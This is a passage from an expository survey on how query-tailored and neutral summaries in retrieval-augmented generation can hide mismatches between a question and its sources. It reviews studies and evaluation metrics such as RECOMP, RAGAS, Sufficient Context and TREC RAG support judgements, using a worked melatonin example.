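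In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft team, tried to separate good abandonment from bad. They asked trained judges to review recordings of search sessions. Of 1,895 searches without a click, the judges rated 53% successful and 47% unsuccessful. These shares don't apply to searches in general, because the sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret.

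The team then trained a model to predict the judges' ratings from searchers' behaviour. In searches without a click, signs of success include spending time on the results page, scrolling little and not rewording the query in a way that suggests difficulty. On these searches, the model's balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judges inferred success from people's behavior, without asking them what they had learned. Someone who asked how Romans told time at night, read about sundials and left would therefore look like a success.

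To tell sufficient answers from misleading ones, researchers would need data on what people believe after reading them. They could hide AI Overviews at random, as Agarwal and Sen did, then ask everyone the original question and mark their answers. The test would need to include questions with false premises and questions whose sources meet only some of their conditions. If people who saw AI Overviews clicked less but answered just as well, the summaries were sufficient. If they more often answered "sundials", the summaries had kept them from learning about the water clocks.

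## Summaries that language models write for a question

A language model that writes a summary chooses its wording as well as its content. Suppose one sentence in the report on the nurses' trial gives the result and says that the participants were nurses. A system that copies whole sentences must include both facts or neither, but a language model can give the result without mentioning the nurses. It can also change "nurses" to "people", or add that doctors sometimes give melatonin to children, which the trial doesn't mention but the model may have learned in training.

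A model that writes its own sentences can also expose a mismatch. For a question about children, it can use the trial's methods to write "the trial included no children", even if the report has no sentence about children to copy.

Someone who reads a summary in a search engine can still open the page. Some RAG systems remove that chance by having one model condense the sources for another:

1. A search step fetches several passages, say five.
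2. A summarising model reads each passage together with the question and writes a short version.
3. An answering model receives the question and the short versions, but not the passages.

This makes the answering model cheaper to run and removes some irrelevant text from its input. But if the summary from step 2 leaves out the nurses, the answering model can't take them into account.

### How RECOMP learned what to keep

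*RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) describes two early versions of the summarising step, which it calls compressors. One picks sentences and the other writes new text. Both condense five passages together, so the answering model can't see which passage a statement came from.

To train the sentence picker, they gave the answering model a question along with one candidate sentence at a time. A sentence that led to the right answer became the positive example, p. Up to five sentences that resembled the question but didn't lead to the right answer became the negative examples, n. The picker then learned to score the question x as more similar to p than to any n, by minimising

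−log [ e^sim(x, p) / (e^sim(x, p) + Σ e^sim(x, n)) ]

Selection hides a mismatch when the picker chooses a sentence that matches the question without helping to answer it. This training penalises that choice. But the picker always returns one or two sentences, depending on the dataset, even if none helps.

The compressor that writes summaries can return an empty text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn the five passages into a summary "that could be used to answer the question". If the answering model did better without the summary, they replaced it with an empty text. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the results.

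On two sets of trivia-style questions, 25% and 16% of the training examples had an empty text in place of a summary. In these examples, the answering model was right without the summary and wrong with it. Examples where the model was wrong both times were dropped. The compressor therefore learned to output nothing when a summary would turn the model's correct answer into a wrong one, which isn't the same as recognising a passage that lacks the answer. On a third set, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, only 4% of the examples were empty. To save money, Xu and colleagues had used only questions whose passages contained the answer.

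They also checked by hand whether the passages supported 30 non-empty summaries from each dataset. The trained compressor's summaries were unfaithful in 7%, 14% and 33% of cases, with the highest rate on HotpotQA. GPT-3.5's summaries were unfaithful somewhat less often overall, at 10%, 3% and 26%.

One of the unfaithful summaries is a clear case of bridging. The question was when episode 12 of the second season of the cartoon *Miraculous Ladybug* would come out. According to the passages, the season would reach Netflix in North America in December 2017, with 13 episodes. The compressor applied the season's Netflix date to the episode, writing that episode 12 "is scheduled for release in December 2017".

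### When the summary lacks the answer

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the answering model copied its answer from the text it was given, even when that text didn't contain the right answer. The last column of the table below combines their figures.

| Text given to the answering model | Contains the right answer | Model copies an answer when the right one is missing | Wrong answers copied, per 100 questions |
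|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 57% | 81% | 35 |
| GPT-3.5's tailored summary | 45% | 85% | 47 |
| Trained compressor's summary | 34% | 39% | 26 |

The answering model got about 37% of the questions right with summaries from either GPT-3.5 or the trained compressor, but it copied far more wrong answers from GPT-3.5's summaries. Xu and colleagues suggest that summaries focused on a question may contain sentences that only seem to answer it. The compressor probably did better partly because it sometimes gave the model nothing to copy.

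The gap between 81% and 85% is weaker evidence that tailoring misleads, because the two figures cover different questions. For some questions in the second row, the passages contained the right answer but GPT-3.5's summary did not. The experiment also had no neutral summaries of similar length for comparison.

### Telling the reader that a passage doesn't help

An empty text leaves the reader to guess why there is no summary. In *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the answering model wrote a note on each passage before it answered. It used the answer from a passage if there was one, and replied "unknown" if no passage was relevant and it didn't know the answer itself.

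When a passage was only weakly relevant, giving useful context but no direct answer, the model was meant to combine it with what it already knew and deduce an answer. That can produce correct answers, but it also means the model is instructed to fill the gap between the passage and the question by inference. A model that reads about the nurses' trial and knows that melatonin affects the body clock might deduce that the drug helps children with jet lag.

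Yu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write such notes. When none of the passages contained the answer, its average accuracy on three sets of questions was 47.7%, 8 points higher than the 39.7% for a version trained to answer without notes. When all the passages contained the answer, the gain was only 2.7 points.

On questions about events after the model's training, writing notes raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 6.1% to 15.0%. (The paper's text gives a larger rise than its table.) Exact-match accuracy fell from 15.6% to 13.7%, so the model still answered about 71% of the questions wrongly, down from 78%. Writing notes also raised the time per question from 0.6 to 12 seconds. A version trained on a mixture of both methods answered without writing notes and kept most of the benefit at the original speed.

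Elicit, an AI research assistant, gives people a similar kind of message. It can fill in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each thing the user wants to know. In an undated email to users, Elicit announced that when it can't provide an answer for a column, it will now try to explain why. For the nurses' trial, the cell under "effect in children" might read "all participants were adults." If the cell were blank, the user couldn't tell whether the paper lacked the information or the tool had failed to find it. The same email announced a column for a summary of the paper, which users can read beside the answers to their specific questions. The email doesn't include figures on how often the explanations are right.

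A summariser can also wrongly report that there is no answer. *RECON* (2025) describes a system whose summariser can state that the retrieved documents don't contain the requested information. This summariser lost relevant information in 14 of the 100 samples checked.

Developers have tried other ways to stop a summariser from forcing an answer. The prompt in *Beyond Perplexity* (2025) includes the question but adds "DO NOT make assumptions or attempt to answer the question". In *K-COMP*, Cho and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write example summaries for training a compressor for medical questions. They gave it the medical terms from each question but not the question itself, because they were concerned that it would otherwise write an answer instead of a summary.

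Some systems instead discard summaries that report no answer. For long documents, *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) has a model summarise each section in relation to the question and then merge the results. The merging prompt tells the model to ignore any summary that reports that its section doesn't address the question. If nine sections of a paper are irrelevant and the tenth mentions the topic in passing, the final summary is based only on the tenth, and the reader isn't told that the other nine were irrelevant.

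### Fourteen ways to present the same pages

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, compared tailored summaries, neutral summaries and several other ways of presenting a source. They retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 real search questions with short factual answers. For 39% of the questions, none of the five pages was known to contain the answer, so they replaced the fifth with one that was.

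They then gave four answering models the pages in fourteen forms. Two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the summaries and other rewritten versions. The neutral summaries condensed each section of a page without reference to the question. For the tailored summaries, the model received the question and the whole page and wrote up to 100 words to help answer the question.

For each form, Ross and colleagues also measured "answer retention", the share of pages containing an accepted answer that still contained one after the change. They used another language model to judge both retention and the accuracy of the final answers.

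| Form of each page | Uses the question | Length | Answer retained | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | No | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| Snippet chosen by word matching | Yes | 4% | 52.8% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| Snippet chosen by a neural model | Yes | 4% | 74.3% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
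| RECOMP's sentence picker, set to keep half | Yes | 51% | 96.9% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| Less useful words removed | No | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| Predictable sentences removed | No | 51% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| Neutral summary by Gemma | No | 44% | 97.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Neutral summary by Llama | No | 28% | 94.4% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 70.6% |
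| Tailored summary by Gemma | Yes | 3% | 95.7% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Tailored summary by Llama | Yes | 2% | 95.2% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Paraphrase by Gemma | No | 103% | 98.9% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Paraphrase by Llama | No | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| List of facts by Gemma | No | 119% | 98.8% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| List of facts by Llama | No | 121% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 80.1% |

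Without any pages, the models got between 40% and 52% of the questions right.

Accuracy was mostly higher when a form kept the answer more often. Among forms that kept it at least 95% of the time, wording, structure, length and whether the form used the question made little difference. Mistral Nemo was the exception. It did worse than the other models with full pages and improved with several of the shorter forms, for reasons that Ross and colleagues couldn't identify.

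Whether neutral or tailored summaries worked better depended on which model wrote them. All four answering models did better with the neutral version of Gemma's summaries, while three of the four did better with the tailored version of Llama's.

But the neutral summaries were more than ten times as long. A neutral summary of 100 words would have to leave out most of a long Wikipedia page, including many of the answers. Tailoring allowed the written summaries to keep the answer at 2% or 3% of the original length, so the question may matter a great deal when space is short. Tailoring also slowed each search by about 59 seconds when the system wrote the summaries one after another, whereas neutral summaries can be ready before anyone asks a question.

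The study provides little evidence about mismatch, because every question came with at least one page that answered it, and retention covers only that page. The tailoring prompt included an instruction to write "No relevant information found" where appropriate, but the retention figures don't measure how often the model did so for the other pages, or how often it made one of them look like an answer. Retention also depends only on whether the answer appears, so a summary could pass even if it dropped a condition such as the patients' age.

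The other pages may have lowered Qwen's accuracy. Qwen was right 87.6% of the time when given only the page containing the answer, and 81.3% when given all five. With Llama's tailored summaries of the five pages, Qwen's accuracy was 80.8%, so the summaries didn't recover the loss. The summaries also omitted the right answer slightly more often than the full pages did, which may have cancelled out some benefit.

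### Neutral summaries can lose the same details

A neutral summary exposes a mismatch only if it keeps the details that limit what a study found. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models keep these details. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. None of the summaries was written to answer a question.

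They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of these things:

- made a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or quantifier;
- put a past finding in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts where a model's summary had a generalised conclusion but the abstract didn't. The second prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

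| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

With the simple request, the rates for four older models on the full set of 200 abstracts ranged from 5% for Claude 2 to 21.5% for LLaMA 2 70B. Across models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the models to produce their least random output cut the odds by 76%.

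Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the systems' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. A neutral summary by a model may therefore protect against mismatch less well than one by a person. However, the newest models in the study date from early 2025, and results differed greatly between models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

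Whether a generalisation hides a mismatch depends on the question. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease. Someone asking about adults would still see that the trial studied a different group. Someone asking about weight would not see that the trial found no effect, and someone asking about effects over several years would not see that it was too short to measure them. Many of the other changes were only to the tense, as when "was associated" became "is associated", and would rarely affect a judgement of relevance.

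Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test tailored summaries, which could be better or worse on this point. A question about children might prompt a model to report the patients' ages, or to write about "patients" in general, which would make the result seem to fit the question.

### Irrelevant passages that look like answers

How much harm a misleading summary does in a RAG system depends on whether the answering model can ignore it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this for irrelevant passages. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that didn't contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't help. The distracting effect is the probability that it answered anyway:

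DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

This is close to a false positive rate for a model reading a single passage. Better search made the problem worse. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and re-ranking the results with a second model made the top ones more distracting still. An irrelevant passage that a good search system ranks highly tends to look like an answer, which is also why it can mislead the answering model.

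Even when the right passage was also present, adding a highly distracting passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. A weakly distracting passage lowered it by 0.5 to 5 points.

Amiraz and colleagues also had a model write distracting passages of several kinds. Of these, passages that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting, and passages that offered a wrong answer while calling it uncertain were the most. In one example, the question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the passage described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. A small model gave that film as its answer, even though it was also given the right passage. This suggests that a tailored summary would make a passage more distracting if it made on-topic material look like an answer or dropped a phrase such as "it's not actually correct".

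Models handle ordinary search results better. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with passages from Wikipedia, and all scored above 80% for robustness. Part of the score is how often a model does at least as well with the passages as without them. But a model that is wrong both times also passes, so the score misses cases where a passage leads a model from one wrong answer to another, or from "I don't know" to a false claim.

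### The closest thing to a direct comparison

None of these experiments compares tailored and neutral summaries of equal length that a model wrote from passages that don't answer the question. Two other experiments come closer to measuring perceived relevance.

Cho and Lee scored their compressor's summaries with a reranker, a model that rates how well a text matches a question. For each medical question, they mixed ten summaries with ten retrieved passages. A summary ranked first for 73% to 83% of the questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% expected in a random order. Cho and Lee count this as a success, and it may be one, since a good summary removes irrelevant text. But the test has no grades for the passages' true relevance, so a compressor that made weak sources look strong would score just as well.

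*SumRank* (Feng, Liu and Dou, 2026) does use such grades. Its system writes a tailored summary of each of 100 search results, and another model ranks the documents from the summaries alone. The paper scores the ranking with NDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant documents are at the top. Because the score depends only on the order, a summariser can raise it by helping the ranking model distinguish more relevant documents from less relevant ones, but not by making every document look equally good.

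They designed the training to prevent what they call "false alignments" with irrelevant documents. The reward for a summary depends on the document:

- If the document is relevant, the reward is the NDCG@10 of the resulting ranking.
- If it is irrelevant and the summariser writes "No Relevant Information Found", the reward is 1, the maximum.
- If it is irrelevant and the summariser writes anything else, the reward is the NDCG@10 minus a penalty.

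The results below are averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, over five sets of web searches like those used in training and five sets from other fields.

| What the ranking model read | Web searches | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| First 128 tokens of each document | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Summary by BART, a general-purpose summariser | 55.0 | 51.3 |
| Summary by Qwen 2.5 7B without the special training | 52.7 | 55.0 |
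| Summary by SumRank 7B | 57.3 | 59.0 |

Tailored summaries from SumRank, a model trained to reject irrelevant documents, led to better rankings than BART's general-purpose summaries or the documents' openings. This is evidence against the idea that tailoring must hide a mismatch. But SumRank's training was also far more suitable than BART's, and the scores don't separate the effects of seeing the question, the training, and the option to report that nothing was relevant.

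The reward also treats relevance as all or nothing. If a document answers part of a question but is labelled irrelevant in the training data, the summariser gets the highest reward for reporting that the document contains no relevant information. That would keep a weak source from looking strong, but it would also hide the useful part.

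## What faithfulness metrics check and what they miss

SumRank's training relied on labels marking each document as relevant or irrelevant. Developers of AI search tools usually have no such labels for their users' questions, so they often have a language model score the output, and many of these scores measure faithfulness.

When a system writes a text from a source to answer a question, three things can go wrong:

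- The source may not support the text. Faithfulness measures this.
- The text may not address the question. Answer relevance measures this.
- The source may not contain what the question asks for. Context relevance measures this, "context" being the usual word for retrieved text.

According to *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), open-source tools popularized this set of measures as the "RAG triad". A summary that hides a mismatch between the question and the source can score well on faithfulness and answer relevance, because neither measure compares the two.

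### How RAGAS computes the three scores

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version of these measures that needs no human-written answers. A language model, originally GPT-3.5, does the judging.

For faithfulness, the model breaks the answer into short statements. It then decides whether the source supports each one, giving a brief explanation before its verdict. If S is the set of statements and V is the set of supported ones, the score is

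F = |V| / |S|

Answer relevance works backwards from the answer. The model reads the answer without the user's question and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns each of these questions, and the user's own question q, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the user's question and the generated ones:

AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

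The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. It does not measure whether the answer is true.

For context relevance, the model copies out the sentences of the source that could help answer the question. If it finds none, or thinks the source can't answer the question, it replies "Insufficient Information". The score is

CR = sentences copied out / all sentences in the source

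Es and colleagues tested the measures on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each measure, annotators picked the better of two answers or two contexts. The one they picked also got the higher score 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 often had trouble picking out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts.

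The faithfulness test was fairly easy. It compared two answers from the same model about events more recent than its training data, one written with the Wikipedia page and one without. The context relevance test hardly tested for mismatch. The worse context was usually the original passage with loosely related sentences added, so both contexts contained the answer. The 70% therefore shows how well the score detects padding, but is little evidence of whether it detects a source that lacks the answer.

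### Scoring the melatonin summary

The tailored summary of the nurses' trial makes three statements: the trial was randomised, the dose was 3 mg, and the drug cut the time taken to fall asleep by 12 minutes. The trial report supports all three. The neutral summary adds that the participants were 60 adult nurses on night shifts, which the report also supports. The bridged summary repeats the tailored summary's three statements but adds that the drug may help children with jet lag.

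For answer relevance, suppose the model generates one question per summary. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Generated question | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 3/3 = 1.00 | How much faster do people fall asleep with melatonin? | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 5/5 = 1.00 | Does melatonin help night-shift nurses fall asleep? | 0.80 |
| Bridged | 3/4 = 0.75 | Can melatonin help children with jet lag? | 0.95 |

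Faithfulness metrics flag the bridged summary but can't distinguish between the other two. Answer relevance could even score the wrong one higher, because mentioning the nurses makes the neutral summary less similar to a question about children.

To catch the mismatch, a metric must compare the question with the original report. Suppose the report has 200 sentences, ten of which describe the drug's effect on sleep. A strict judge would reply "Insufficient Information", for a score of 0, while a lenient one might copy out the ten sentences, for a score of 10/200, or 0.05.

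That score of 0.05 is hard to interpret, though, because a low score can mean that a source is long rather than unsuitable. A 200-sentence report on a trial in children with jet lag would also score 0.05 if ten of its sentences answered the question.

The check fails if the judge reads the tailored summary instead of the report. The summary is one sentence long, so a lenient judge would copy it out and give it a perfect score of 1/1. A strict judge might notice that it mentions neither children nor jet lag, but could not tell from it that the participants were adults. With the bridged summary, even a strict judge would find what looks like an answer. Cho and Lee's test, in which a reranker compared tailored summaries with the question, has the same weakness.

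An answer can become unfaithful to its sources in the same way when one model summarizes the sources and another answers from the summaries. If the second model generates the claim that melatonin may help children with jet lag, a checker that compares it only with the query-tailored summary will mark it as supported, even though the trial report doesn't support it.

Evaluation tools also define faithfulness differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which checks for claims that contradict the context. Answers written without context had nothing to contradict, so they scored 0.978, while answers from the retrieval methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The bridged melatonin summary could also pass under that definition, since a trial in nurses doesn't contradict a claim about children.

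Faithfulness metrics can also miss changes in certainty. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that can treat a hedged finding and a firmer restatement as equivalent when they cover the same topic. Such a checker may accept a summary that says melatonin helps travellers when the report says only that it "might" help.

### Can the source answer the question?

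*Sufficient Context* checks the source against the question more directly, by testing whether the retrieved text allows some plausible answer. The rater may combine facts but may not invent a link between them. For example, a text stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. By the same rule, a result for adult nurses isn't sufficient for a question about children.

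To automate the check, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro read the question and the retrieved text, work through a list of smaller questions, and give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text was sufficient. They tested it on 115 deliberately hard cases that people had labelled. The insufficient texts often contained closely related material, such as a name from the question.

With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini agreed with the human label in 93% of cases. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about four of the 53 insufficient texts and wrongly rejected about four sufficient ones. Without the example, its accuracy was 87%. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer was 81% accurate, but that method requires already knowing the answer.

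This is good evidence that a model can spot a weakly relevant source when it reads the source itself. But the test was small, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether a rejected source answers half the question or none of it.

The researchers then gave the same questions and texts to five models and recorded whether each answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

| Model | Insufficient text: correct | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: wrong |
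|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

When the text was insufficient, all five models declined to answer at least half the time, but they gave wrong answers in 15% to 40% of cases. Claude was wrong more than ten times as often with insufficient text as with sufficient text. The models date from 2024 and only about 52 questions had insufficient text, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

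On three larger sets of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 33% to 61% of the cases where the text was insufficient to answer the question. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. In others, the model's training supplied the answer or a missing step. A correct answer is thus weak evidence that the source matched the question.

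For the same reason, declining every question whose retrieved text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The researchers instead combined the judgment of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

### Well-supported answers that miss the question

The split between support and relevance showed up early in AI search. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four search engines on 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. They used two measures:

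- Citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

Suppose an answer has four factual sentences and five citations. Recall is 50% if the citations fully support two of the sentences, and precision is 80% if four of the citations support the sentences they are attached to. A citation that supports part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

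Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, before they checked its citations.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

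The engines with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. But this correlation is based on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. An engine that copies sentences from a page will have accurate citations, but the sentences may not answer the question. For the query "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?", the search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from them, so its citations were accurate, but its answer was about biological evolution rather than the evolution of society.

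A faithfulness score would not have detected this mismatch, but a reader could, because the copied text was plainly about biology. The melatonin summary contains no such obvious sign of a mismatch.

Faithfulness scores can sometimes reveal a mismatch indirectly. Citation recall was only 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which web pages seldom answer directly. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines write unsupported sentences when the search finds no direct answer. If so, a low score may indicate that the sources didn't fit the question. But a model that keeps to what its sources say, as Bing Chat did, can score well even when the sources don't fit.

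Later studies disagree about whether people notice poor citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to their own question. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, and the two effects were almost equal (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). The analysis is correlational, so something else about those answers may have attracted the votes.

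*SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that users clearly preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations, and rated answers lower when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. People who ask scientific questions may check sources more carefully, but neither result shows that they would notice a missing condition such as the patients' age.

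### Citations chosen to fit an answer

A source can also support a statement without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation "correct" if the source supports the statement, which is what faithfulness means elsewhere in this field. They call it "faithful" only if the source influenced the answer. A model might instead state from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then look for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalisation.

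They tested for it in Command R+, a model built for RAG:

1. The model answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a cited phrase, usually two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage without any explanation.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its sources.

When the phrase reappeared in the model's answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if that passage was chosen at random. The figure was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

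So a few matching words made a passage on the right topic far more likely to be cited. A tailored summary can similarly make a marginal source look central. But the test doesn't prove that the answers came from memory, since there is some reason to cite a passage about penguins that ends with the right penguin's name. Wallat and colleagues also tested only one compressed model, and acknowledge that they would need to examine its internal workings to confirm the explanation.

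One of their examples shows that citation scores can be high even when the sources contribute nothing to the answer. The question is how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model's answer is three months, with citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months". Citation precision would be high if the sources fully supported the cited words, even if none of them mentioned how long the coma lasted.

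### How TREC judges support

The largest comparison of human and machine judgements of support is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. A sentence without a citation counted as having no support.

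GPT-4o's prompt contained the sentence and the passage but not the user's question, so it had no basis for judging whether the sentence might mislead the person who asked. Liu and colleagues had instead asked annotators whether an ordinary listener who knew the question and the rest of the answer would accept the sentence with "according to the cited pages" in front of it. Someone who had asked about children might take the melatonin sentence to be about children, and an annotator could reject it for that reason.

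On 22 topics, the human assessors, working independently, chose the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of 6,742 cases. Chance alone would produce a match about 34% of the time, given how often each used the three labels. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors.

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%, probably in part because the label influenced them. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the submissions similarly in both conditions, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

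Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 cases in which a human assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. That person sided with GPT-4o in just over half and with the first assessor in about a third. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported because the passage had a similar theme, even though the passage supported none of its content, and this error is more likely when the source is only weakly relevant.

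In 2025, the track used GPT-OSS 120B as the machine judge. Upadhyay and colleagues report that it also ranked systems much as the assessors did, with more variation on individual topics. In one of their examples, a sentence in an answer earned full support from a cited page on college sport, although it told the user almost nothing new. The user wanted to know about sport's effect on society, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". The sentence said that the impact of sport was multi-faceted and listed those same four things.

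The track also measures whether answers include key facts, called nuggets. Language models extract these facts from relevant documents, assessors edit them, and judges then look for them in each answer. The best submission covered 39% of the essential facts under fully manual scoring. A sentence that only repeats the question would add little to this score.

### The newest benchmarks

Recent evaluations combine these measures differently. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends checks of claims and citations from text to images, audio and video. RAGBench, a 100,000-example dataset described in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, labels relevance, use of the sources, completeness and faithfulness separately.

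TREC's 2026 track asked for reports of up to 1,024 words. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists three measures for these reports: human preferences between pairs, marks against a rubric, and coverage of key facts. It lists no separate score for whether the citations support the text. In reports from the team's own system, people found 46% of the essential facts, while the automatic method found only 8%.

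Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), another participating team, found in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that preference judgements are a poor substitute for checking whether cited sources support an answer. When they compared their systems before submission, separate citation checks revealed weaknesses that side-by-side judgements by language models had missed. Changing only the judging model moved one system's win rate from 17.5% to 45%.

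### Do published evaluations check all three relations?

It may be unfair to blame faithfulness metrics for missing a mismatch, because they are meant to detect invention, and a summary that invents nothing should get full marks. Keeping the three scores separate also helps developers find the fault. *ragR* (2026), which describes a toolkit for the R programming language, points out that reading the scores together helps distinguish a search that found the wrong text from a model that misused the right text. This defence depends on people reporting all three scores.

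Many do. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026), a study of small language models, scores all three relations and correctness. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), which evaluates a Danish encyclopedia's question-answering system, scores the three relations but not correctness.

| Evaluation | Text to source | Text to question | Source to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Citation recall and precision | Perceived usefulness | Not scored |
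| Upadhyay and colleagues (TREC 2025) | Support | Coverage of key facts | Relevance grades |
| *Retromorphic Testing* | Support for claims | Not scored | Not scored |
| *ragR* | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context precision and recall |
| *Little Brains, Big Feats* | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
| *The Coverage Illusion* | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Retrieval quality |

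These six aren't a random sample, but they suggest that evaluations of whole RAG systems now commonly include all three relations. The two that leave out at least one relation are an early audit and a tool designed only to check faithfulness.

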